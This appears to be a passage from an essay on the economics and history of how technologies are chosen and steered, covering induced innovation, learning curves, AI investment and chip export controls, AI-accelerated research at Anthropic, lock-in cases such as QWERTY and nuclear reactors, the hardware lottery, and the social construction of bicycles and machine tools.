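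However, these facts are about adoption. Allen connects adoption to invention by arguing that developing a machine is expensive, so it pays only where people will use the machine. His argument is plausible, but counting the jennies in use cannot test it. One of his own examples also fits Salter better than Hicks. By the mid-nineteenth century, British engineers had cut the coal a steam engine burned per horsepower-hour from 45 pounds to two, even though coal was the cheap input. This saving made the engines worth using in countries where coal was expensive.

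The main dispute is about wages. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 records of hand spinners' earnings. Allen had assumed that a good full-time spinner made a pound of yarn a day, but most spinners made less than half that. They barely supported themselves, and their pay did not rise sharply in the mid-eighteenth century. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, had argued, in response to an earlier version of this work, that nobody knows how many hours these women worked. Much of the output data also came from spinning schools and charities, which took in people who could not yet spin or could not support themselves. Humphries and Schneider answered in *Wages at the wheel* with a larger dataset, in which spinners earned little even compared with other women.

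Low daily earnings don't show that spinning was cheap for merchants, because they generally paid by weight. A spinner who earned fourpence for half a pound of yarn cost the merchant as much per pound as one who earned eightpence for a whole pound, and a merchant would compare that cost per pound with the cost of using a jenny. The flat trend in pay is a bigger problem for Allen's argument. If spinners' wages did not rise, they can't explain why the jenny came in the 1760s and not decades earlier.

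### Demand-pull and technology-push

The return on an invention also depends on how many people will buy it. In the demand-pull view, invention follows what buyers want, while in the technology-push view it follows advances in science and engineering. The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand in the 1960s. He found that patents on railway equipment rose and fell with investment in railways, and concluded that expected profits largely determined how much people invented in each industry. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test with 443 corporations and found a weaker but still substantial link between demand and invention.

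Mowery and Rosenberg, in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticised studies that treated demand as the dominant influence on innovation. Many of these studies looked back at successful innovations, which by definition had found buyers. They also used "demand" so loosely that it covered almost any human need. People needed a cure for tuberculosis for thousands of years before antibiotics, so the need cannot explain why the cure came in the 1940s. A passage in Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* describes economic need as a "focusing device" that directs inventors' attention but does not guarantee success. Rich societies also invent a great deal without any pressing need, and the passage gives iPods and Botox as examples.

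A better test uses a change in demand that has nothing to do with science. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population, which enlarged the market for some drugs and shrank it for others. They estimated in 2004 that a 1% larger potential market led to 4–6% more new drugs of that type. This is good evidence that demand matters, but the study counted drugs that reached the market, and companies may already have had some of the underlying compounds.

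### When abundance attracts invention

Hicks expected inventors to economise on what is scarce. Schmookler's argument suggests that they should also be drawn to what is abundant, because an invention that works with a common input has more users. Acemoglu (2001), in *Directed Technical Change*, put both effects into one model. Suppose that one kind of invention helps skilled workers, of whom there are H, and another kind helps unskilled workers, of whom there are L. The relative value of the two kinds of invention is

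V_H/V_L = (p_H/p_L)^(1/β) × (H/L)

where p_H and p_L are the prices of what each group produces and β is labour's weight in production. The first factor is the price effect, which favours inventions for the scarce group because its products are expensive. The second is the market-size effect, which favours inventions for the larger group.

Having more skilled workers enlarges the market for inventions they use but lowers the prices of what they make. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, calculates the net effect on V_H/V_L, the value of inventions for skilled workers relative to those for unskilled workers. With existing technology held fixed, this ratio is proportional to (H/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where H/L is the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one group can replace the other. The market-size effect is larger than the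 price effect if σ is greater than one. If σ is 1.5, doubling H/L raises the relative value of inventions for skilled workers by 26%. If σ is 0.5, it halves that relative value.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2. So the growing number of educated workers in the twentieth century should have encouraged technology that suited them, and it did. In the nineteenth century, the number of unskilled workers grew, and machine-made interchangeable parts displaced skilled artisans. Acemoglu built the model partly to explain these trends, so they are not an independent test of it. The model is useful because it shows what to measure when two economic arguments conflict.

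### Learning curves and solar power

Prices steer invention, but production also changes prices. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is

C(x) = C₁x⁻ᵇ

where x is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first one and b determines how fast costs fall. For a 20% fall per doubling, b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, when producers have made 1,024 times as many units, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of where it started.

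Solar panels have followed a curve like this for decades. At 2019 prices, a panel cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, an average fall of just over 20% per doubling. For much of that time, solar power was too expensive for most buyers, and governments paid the difference. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed people who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply them. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies that enlarged the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012.

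A learning curve alone doesn't show that producing more of something lowers its cost, because people also buy more of it when it gets cheaper. The Second World War allows a cleaner test, since the American government ordered aircraft and ships to fight the war, not because they had become cheap. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used wartime records to estimate that production experience caused about half of the fall in costs. If something similar holds for solar panels, subsidies made solar power cheap considerably sooner, but its cost would have fallen somewhat without them.

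### Paying for AI

AI companies are also spending well ahead of their returns. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent nearly $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it on chips and data centres. Early in 2026 they told investors to expect between $490 billion and $520 billion that year. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and would end the year with annualised revenue of over $20 billion. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. OpenAI later gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030, but that still depended on future sales.

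In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in the first months of 2026. He points out that this revenue gives companies more money for compute. Demand therefore helps explain how fast companies build AI now, but it explains much less about how the technology began, since GPT-2 had almost no paying customers when OpenAI built it.

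The cost of training leading models has risen, while the price of using a model with a given level of ability has fallen. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, fast enough to pass $1 billion by 2027. In March 2025 it estimated that the price of using a model with a given level of performance was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A company can pay much less if it waits and only tries to match last year's best model, but a company that wants to lead has to raise the money now, so the timing of progress depends on what investors believe.

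Total spending is also much larger than the cost of the final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of the research and development money paid for experiments and models that the company did not release.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Acemoglu and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson think current incentives push companies too far towards replacing workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argued that AI that assists people can create more value than AI that replaces them, because it lets them do new things, and that it also leaves them with bargaining power. US taxes favour replacement. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective tax rate on labour was over 25%, while the rate on software and equipment had fallen to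 about 5%. A firm could therefore save money by installing a machine slightly worse than the worker it replaced.

Mechanize, the company behind the essay by Barnett and colleagues, sees the same incentive as a reason to expect full automation. When it launched in 2025, it estimated that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide. It used these figures to show the size of the market, but they are an upper limit on what employers would pay, not a forecast of sales. Employers might pay far less than 90% of the wage for a system that did 90% of a job if they still needed a person for the rest.

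The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb questioned the distinction in 2023, arguing that automating one person's task can assist somebody else. For instance, satellite navigation automated the London taxi driver's hard-won knowledge of the streets, so many more people could drive for a living.

Early evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve about 14% more issues an hour, with the largest gains for novices. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by a relative 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, with the falls concentrated where people used AI to automate work. AI that assists workers and AI that automates their work both evidently have buyers, so the tax difference could affect how much of each gets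 built. The tax difference matters less if one general model can do both, because developers then don't have to choose, and each employer can decide how to use it.

### Chinese developers and scarce chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow a rival. This looks like a test of induced innovation, because one input suddenly became scarce. Compute and good algorithms are probably hard to substitute for each other (in Acemoglu's terms, σ is below one). If so, the price effect should dominate, and developers short of chips should try harder to get more out of each one.

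DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. NVIDIA had made the H800 in response to US export restrictions. It calculated about as fast as NVIDIA's best chip but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. The US government banned the H800 too, a year after the first restrictions. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, and designed the model so that it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one piece of text. The final training run cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price for the chips, excluding earlier research and experiments.

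The work on communication is the best evidence for induced innovation, because it addressed a specific weakness of the H800. The other work is less convincing evidence. Years earlier, Google had published designs that use only some of their parameters at a time, and the French company Mistral released such a model in 2023, both without facing export controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, but the fall in prices that Epoch AI measured is consistent with his claim.

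Chinese companies also made up for the shortage of advanced chips by using more electricity, a cheaper input. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that links 384 of its own chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system had nearly twice the computing power of NVIDIA's 72-chip equivalent and used about four times as much electricity. This trade-off makes sense in a country that can add power stations more easily than it can make advanced chips, much as wasteful kilns made sense to English potters with cheap coal.

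We can't determine from this evidence whether the export controls helped or hurt Chinese AI overall, because we can't observe how it would have developed without them. We also don't know how scarce chips were. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the controls began, other firms smuggled chips or rented them abroad, and Washington tightened and loosened the rules several times. Even if scarcity leads to innovation, it may still hurt the people who face it. Engineers who spend months working around slow connections lose that time for other work, and an efficient method is usually more valuable to somebody with more chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money.

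### AI as a substitute for researchers

Skilled researchers are scarce too. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Hicks's argument implies that such prices give AI companies a strong incentive to find a substitute. An obvious one is compute, which a company can buy in place of some of the people it cannot hire if its models can do research.

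Models have become much better at some research tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Fifteen months later, they had nearly mastered it. The effect on people's productivity is harder to measure. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* includes evidence that newer models speed programmers up, but by then the trial's method had become unreliable, partly because many programmers did not want to work without AI.

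The most detailed study of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

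METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or three times. The public evidence comes mainly from an index combining many tests, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

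METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer. Companies can speed up by finding a productive new method, even if AI did little of the research.

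Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to protect details that could help other developers move faster. METR could describe in general terms what was removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities.

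METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

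If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each had contributed half and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a simple model, algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute), so tripling it with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up in algorithms, which gives a range of four to nine times, but raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

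The square root in that formula assumes that a company can partly make up for a shortage of experiments with more thought. If it cannot, extra labour soon stops helping. Readers discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the same problem arises within a researcher's working day. If half of the work is writing code and nothing can replace the other half, the researcher could at most double their output, even if writing code took no time.

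METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. That forecast depends heavily on how well AI labour can make up for limited experimental compute, which much of the redacted analysis was about.

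## Lock-in

When the cost of a product falls as people make more of it, whichever design sells first gets an advantage and can win even if its rival would have turned out better. Economists call a result path-dependent if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present costs and preferences. Lock-in occurs when an early lead makes a design costly to replace.

### Arthur's adoption model

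The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked what happens when two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from using the same technology as others. Nobody owns either technology, and buyers consider only what each one offers when they choose.

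*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a version with numbers. Buyers who prefer technology A initially value it at 10 and technology B at 8. Buyers who prefer B have the opposite values. Every ten adoptions of a technology add one point to its value for everyone. At first people follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. But once A leads by more than 20, it is worth more even to people who prefer B. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets that far ahead.

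Sooner or later, chance will produce one of these leads. If A needs a lead of a to win over everyone and B needs a lead of b, the average wait is a × b buyers, and

P(A wins) = b/(a + b)

Here both need a lead of 21, so each wins half the time, after an average of 441 buyers. If it takes exactly 441, the winner has 231 adoptions and the loser 210, so the market is still almost evenly split when the winner is decided.

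Higher quality improves a technology's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If the people who prefer A valued it six points more than B, instead of two, B would need a lead of 61 to win them over, and A would win about 74% of the time.

Arthur concluded that when returns rise with adoption, the result can be inefficient, small taxes or subsidies may not change it, and nobody can predict it from costs and tastes alone. None of this applies if a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, as hydroelectricity does when the best dam sites run out. Buyers then move to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market.

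In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) explained the same process with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Balls are drawn at random, and each is returned with another of the same colour. If the first is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. In this simple version, the share of red balls eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. A single winner requires stronger feedback, such as making the chance of drawing a colour proportional to the square of its number of balls. After one red draw, the chance of another is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. After two it is 90%, and after three it is 94%. There is a 54% chance that every later draw will match the first.

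In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur also considered buyers who all have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at the start and gains one point per ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 but gains three. Each buyer sensibly chooses A, which is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead. The buyers miss the better technology even though luck plays no part.

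Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that somebody could profit by preventing lock-in to a worse technology. A company that owned B, the better technology, could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. On Arthur's figures, the first buyer would need a subsidy of six points and the next slightly less. B would need no more help after a total of 63 points. If the company waited until 90 people had adopted A, the total would be about 383. The objection is good when somebody owns the better technology and can foresee its value early, but much weaker for new technologies whose eventual value nobody knows.

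### What the QWERTY dispute established

David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years rearranging the keys so that the typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, would not jam. The gun maker Remington then began manufacturing the machine and finished the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival typewriters had no typebars and used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 their main makers began to offer QWERTY as well.

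David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. A typist's training had to match the keyboard in the office. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more useful to typists. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the layout of a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

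David also thought the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented another layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) gives the reported gain as about 74%, but notes that Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments David relied on were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2–6%. The US government ran a trial in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

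An advantage that small is rarely worth pursuing. If retraining took 100 hours, a typist who became 5% faster would need about 2,000 hours of typing, or a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. Most computers now let people switch to Dvorak in software, without buying a new machine, but very few people do.

The critics were less successful at explaining how QWERTY won. They showed that typists with other keyboards had won well-known speed contests, and argued that manufacturers could have trained typists for their own machines. Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did this when QWERTY was becoming dominant. He also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, who estimated QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%. QWERTY probably won through an accident of timing, and the accident probably did little harm.

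### Harmless and correctable lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, lock-in is harmless because the alternative would have been no better. In the second, it is regrettable because the alternative was better, but nobody could have known in time. In the third, it is correctable because people know, or knew, of a better alternative that was worth the cost of switching, but did not switch. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third is a market failure, and doubt that anyone has found a real case.

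Railway gauge is mostly a case of regrettable lock-in. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the gauge he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, 4 feet 8½ inches. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Over half the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. Many engineers would prefer a wider one, but not strongly enough to pay for the conversion.

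Britain's small coal wagons come closer to a correctable case of lock-in. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law made railways either carry them or pay compensation. No railway could save much until most of the old wagons were gone, which didn't happen until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Scott did not work out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the cost, so even this case might not satisfy Liebowitz and Margolis.

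Their test is useful for deciding whether to blame markets, but it is too strict for deciding whether technology could have taken another course, because even harmless lock-in shows that a different design could have won.

### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the reactor. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light-water reactors early and developed them heavily for submarines. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design for the first American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and had it running in less than four years. During the Cold War, the government cared more about demonstrating peaceful nuclear power quickly than about finding the best reactor. Engineers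 learned more about this type of reactor with each plant, so it remained the sensible choice for the next one.

*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further than Cowan and describes the alternatives that light water reactors blocked as both safer and more economical. That is hard to establish because hardly anyone built them. Rickover complained in 1953 that reactors on paper are almost always simple, small and cheap, while real ones are late and expensive.

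Gas-graphite reactors allow a fairer comparison, because Britain and France did build them. Britain's Calder Hall began supplying electricity in 1956, a year before Shippingport, and the two countries promoted the design for 15 years. An early start and generous government support were not enough to keep it on the market. According to a passage from the researchers Bupp and Derian, reproduced in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, France sold the last such plant in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. This does not prove that light water was the better design, since it had the Navy's experience and the large American market behind it, but it makes it less likely that light water's dominance was purely accidental. Canada's heavy-water reactor survived as a competitor. Public opposition later reduced orders for new plants, which left other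 designs with fewer chances to catch up.

### Paradigms and momentum

Arthur's model deals with buyers choosing between existing products. In 1982 the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi adapted the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm to explain how engineers' options narrow when they decide which products to develop. A technological paradigm is a shared view of which problems are worth solving and which scientific principles and materials to use. A technological trajectory is the line of improvement that engineers pursue within a paradigm, usually towards a better trade-off between a few agreed measures, such as speed and cost.

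One of Dosi's examples was semiconductors. Once engineers had settled on silicon circuits, making the parts smaller was the obvious way forward. Science, markets and government buyers can influence which paradigm takes hold, but engineers working within one tend to overlook possibilities outside it. A smooth trend such as Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, may therefore depend on an earlier choice of what to improve.

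Large systems also resist change because organisations try to keep their staff and equipment in use. The American historian Thomas Hughes, who developed the idea of technological momentum, studied the German chemical company BASF, which learned to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. After the First World War it had plants and specialists to keep busy, so it used similar methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil. In December 1933 the company's successor, IG Farben, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes concluded that people can shape a system fairly easily while it is young, but that it influences them more as it matures.

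Momentum can run out if a system becomes too expensive. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about Hughes's history of British electricity, in which Britain kept small local power systems, partly because it preferred local control, until they cost too much. Dafoe dates the switch to a national grid to the Second World War, but Parliament had legislated for the grid in 1926, so peacetime costs must have caused much of the switch.

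### The hardware lottery

AI researchers have often depended on chips that other people designed for other purposes. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Training one consists mostly of matrix multiplication, a huge number of simple calculations that a machine can do simultaneously. Ordinary processors can follow complicated instructions, but data must travel between the processor and its memory through a single channel, which made networks with many layers impractical.

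Graphics chips were much better than ordinary processors at training neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. Software had also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems of logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

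Neural networks made little progress for decades because the available hardware did not suit them, and succeeded once suitable hardware arrived. Their history shows that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea, but not that it can exclude one for ever, especially while computing of every kind is getting cheaper.

The transformer's success depended less on luck, because its inventors designed it with the hardware in mind. The older LSTMs read text one piece at a time, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. A transformer can process every piece of a training passage at once, and its inventors trained their larger version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Chip designers then adapted their chips to the transformer. In 2022 NVIDIA announced the H100, which has a component called the Transformer Engine, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers.

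*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) encourages researchers to influence hardware deliberately by writing algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. Few researchers have that much influence. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million over two to three years. Manufacturers need a chip's intended use to last more than three years, so they concentrate on models that already have customers. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. Hooker does not claim that capsule networks would have succeeded on different hardware, and admits that this is hard to know for any idea.

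### Rivals to the transformer

Other chips have broken NVIDIA's near-monopoly. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them. But TPUs, like NVIDIA's chips, are designed for matrix multiplication, so their success does little to help models that need a different kind of calculation.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model starts with a rough version of a whole passage and refines it repeatedly. In 2025 the start-up Inception Labs released a commercial model of this kind, and Google demonstrated an experimental one. Text diffusion may be less vulnerable than this suggests, because many such models use transformers and can run on the same chips.

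Some alternatives to the transformer have been adopted as parts of transformers. The transformer's central operation, attention, compares each piece of text with the others, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. In September and October 2025, two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot, released models that used a form of linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth.

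MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved in the opposite direction, from linear attention in most layers of a model released in January 2025 to full attention in its M2 model that October. Its engineers said that linear attention, which needs less computation, had done worse on complex reasoning at large scale, and that its software was less mature. The immature software is the kind of handicap Hooker describes, but poor reasoning is a weakness of the method itself. Both were reasons to return to full attention, so we can't tell which mattered more.

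In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) look for the decisions that produced today's leading models and for dead ends that might reveal alternatives. They choose not to assume that the current situation was inevitable. That is a sensible way to start, but an abandoned project is evidence of a real alternative only if it could have worked.

### Was the winner simply better?

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that claims of path dependence in technology are "probably overstated". He thinks the winning path was often much more viable than the others, and that heavy early investment in a different one would often have made no lasting difference.

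The history of cars partly supports Arthur. He thought that petrol cars had gained a small, temporary lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898 that later proved impossible to overcome. He cited a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. But steam cars never came back. Electric cars had also lost to petrol, but they returned with the help of large subsidies once batteries had improved enough. A century of investment in petrol engines and filling stations may have delayed their return.

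Arthur's model is compatible with Dafoe's view, since the more attractive technology wins more often. Arthur and Dafoe disagree about how often it loses, and we would need something like repeated trials to find out. The closest we have is countries choosing independently, which should lead them to the same design if the outcome depends on merit and to different ones if it depends on early luck. People drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others, and Spain and India still have their own railway gauges, so some standards clearly do depend on luck. AI has had no such trial, because although American and Chinese companies both build transformers, they read the same research and have trained many of their models on NVIDIA's chips.

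Researchers could also compare designs more fairly. They usually test a new design against a transformer that thousands of people have spent years refining. It would be better to put equal effort into both designs and to count arithmetic operations instead of hours, so that a design gains nothing from suiting the chip. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations when they compared transformers with LSTMs, so the advantage they found for transformers is good evidence that the transformer did not win only because it suited graphics chips. The years of refinement may still explain part of that advantage.

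The most useful comparison would be how fast each design improves. Suppose a rival's loss above the floor is 10% higher than a transformer's in a small experiment, but falls slightly faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05. The rival would catch up only after compute had grown about 14,000-fold. Small experiments could easily miss a difference of 0.01 in the exponent, and a company that saw only the 10% deficit would have little reason to pay for a larger run.

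## Choices by inventors, firms and funders

A company deciding whether to pay for a larger training run has to judge an unproven design, and sensible people can judge it differently. Constructivists study how such disagreements end. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker apply to technology a rule from the sociology of science, that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Physicists once believed in both X-rays, which exist, and N-rays, which don't, and under this rule a researcher can't explain the belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist. For technology, the rule means a historian can't explain a design's success just by saying it worked best, because people first had to agree on what it was supposed to do.

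### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. Their method starts by identifying relevant social groups, meaning people who see a device in the same way. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn. A wheel 1.5 metres across covered 4.7 metres per turn. Athletic young men enjoyed the speed and the danger, while many other people saw a machine that could throw them over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility, meaning that groups disagree about what the same object is and whether it works.

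Closure is the end of disagreement over a design. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, design work stops when the relevant groups accept that a device works for them, which is different from its working in some objective sense. Makers sometimes simply announce that they have solved the problem, for instance by advertising a bicycle as safe. In other cases, people redefine the problem. The lecture notes *The Social Construction* give the example of John Dunlop's air-filled tyre, which he meant to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration, and others thought the tyre ugly and impractical, but they came to accept it because it was faster. By about 1898, people took for granted that a bicycle had air tyres and a diamond-shaped frame.

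The groups clearly influenced which qualities mattered, but physical facts explain more of the outcome than the rule about equal explanation allows. Racers changed their minds about air tyres because riders who used them won. Chains also let makers gear a small wheel to travel as far per turn of the pedals as a large one, which removed the trade-off between speed and safety. Once both parts were available, one design suited nearly everyone, and it is hard to imagine the high-wheeler surviving even if the groups had been different.

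A better example of a social decision is the definition of a racing bicycle that cycling's governing body adopted in 1934. It excluded recumbents, bicycles that the rider pedals lying back, a year after Francis Faure had used one to break the record for distance cycled in an hour. Racing might have made recumbents more popular, although they are also harder to see in traffic.

### Machine tools

Racing cyclists could choose whether to buy an air tyre, but factory workers have to use the machines their managers choose. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) studied the automation of machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller American firms developed a system called record-playback. A skilled machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. Numerical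 control replaced the machinist's example with instructions that programmers worked out from a drawing. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first numerically controlled machine in 1952.

The Air Force had spent at least $62 million on numerical control by 1959. At first, only one manufacturer was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955, when the only complete numerically controlled machine tool was in MIT's laboratory, promoters of the technology got the Air Force to change its order for a stockpile of machine tools to numerically controlled ones. The Air Force paid to install and maintain more than 100 of them in contractors' factories. It also made a programming language called APT the industry standard. APT needed large computers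 and highly trained programmers, and Noble thinks it held back simpler languages, which small workshops could have used, for a decade.

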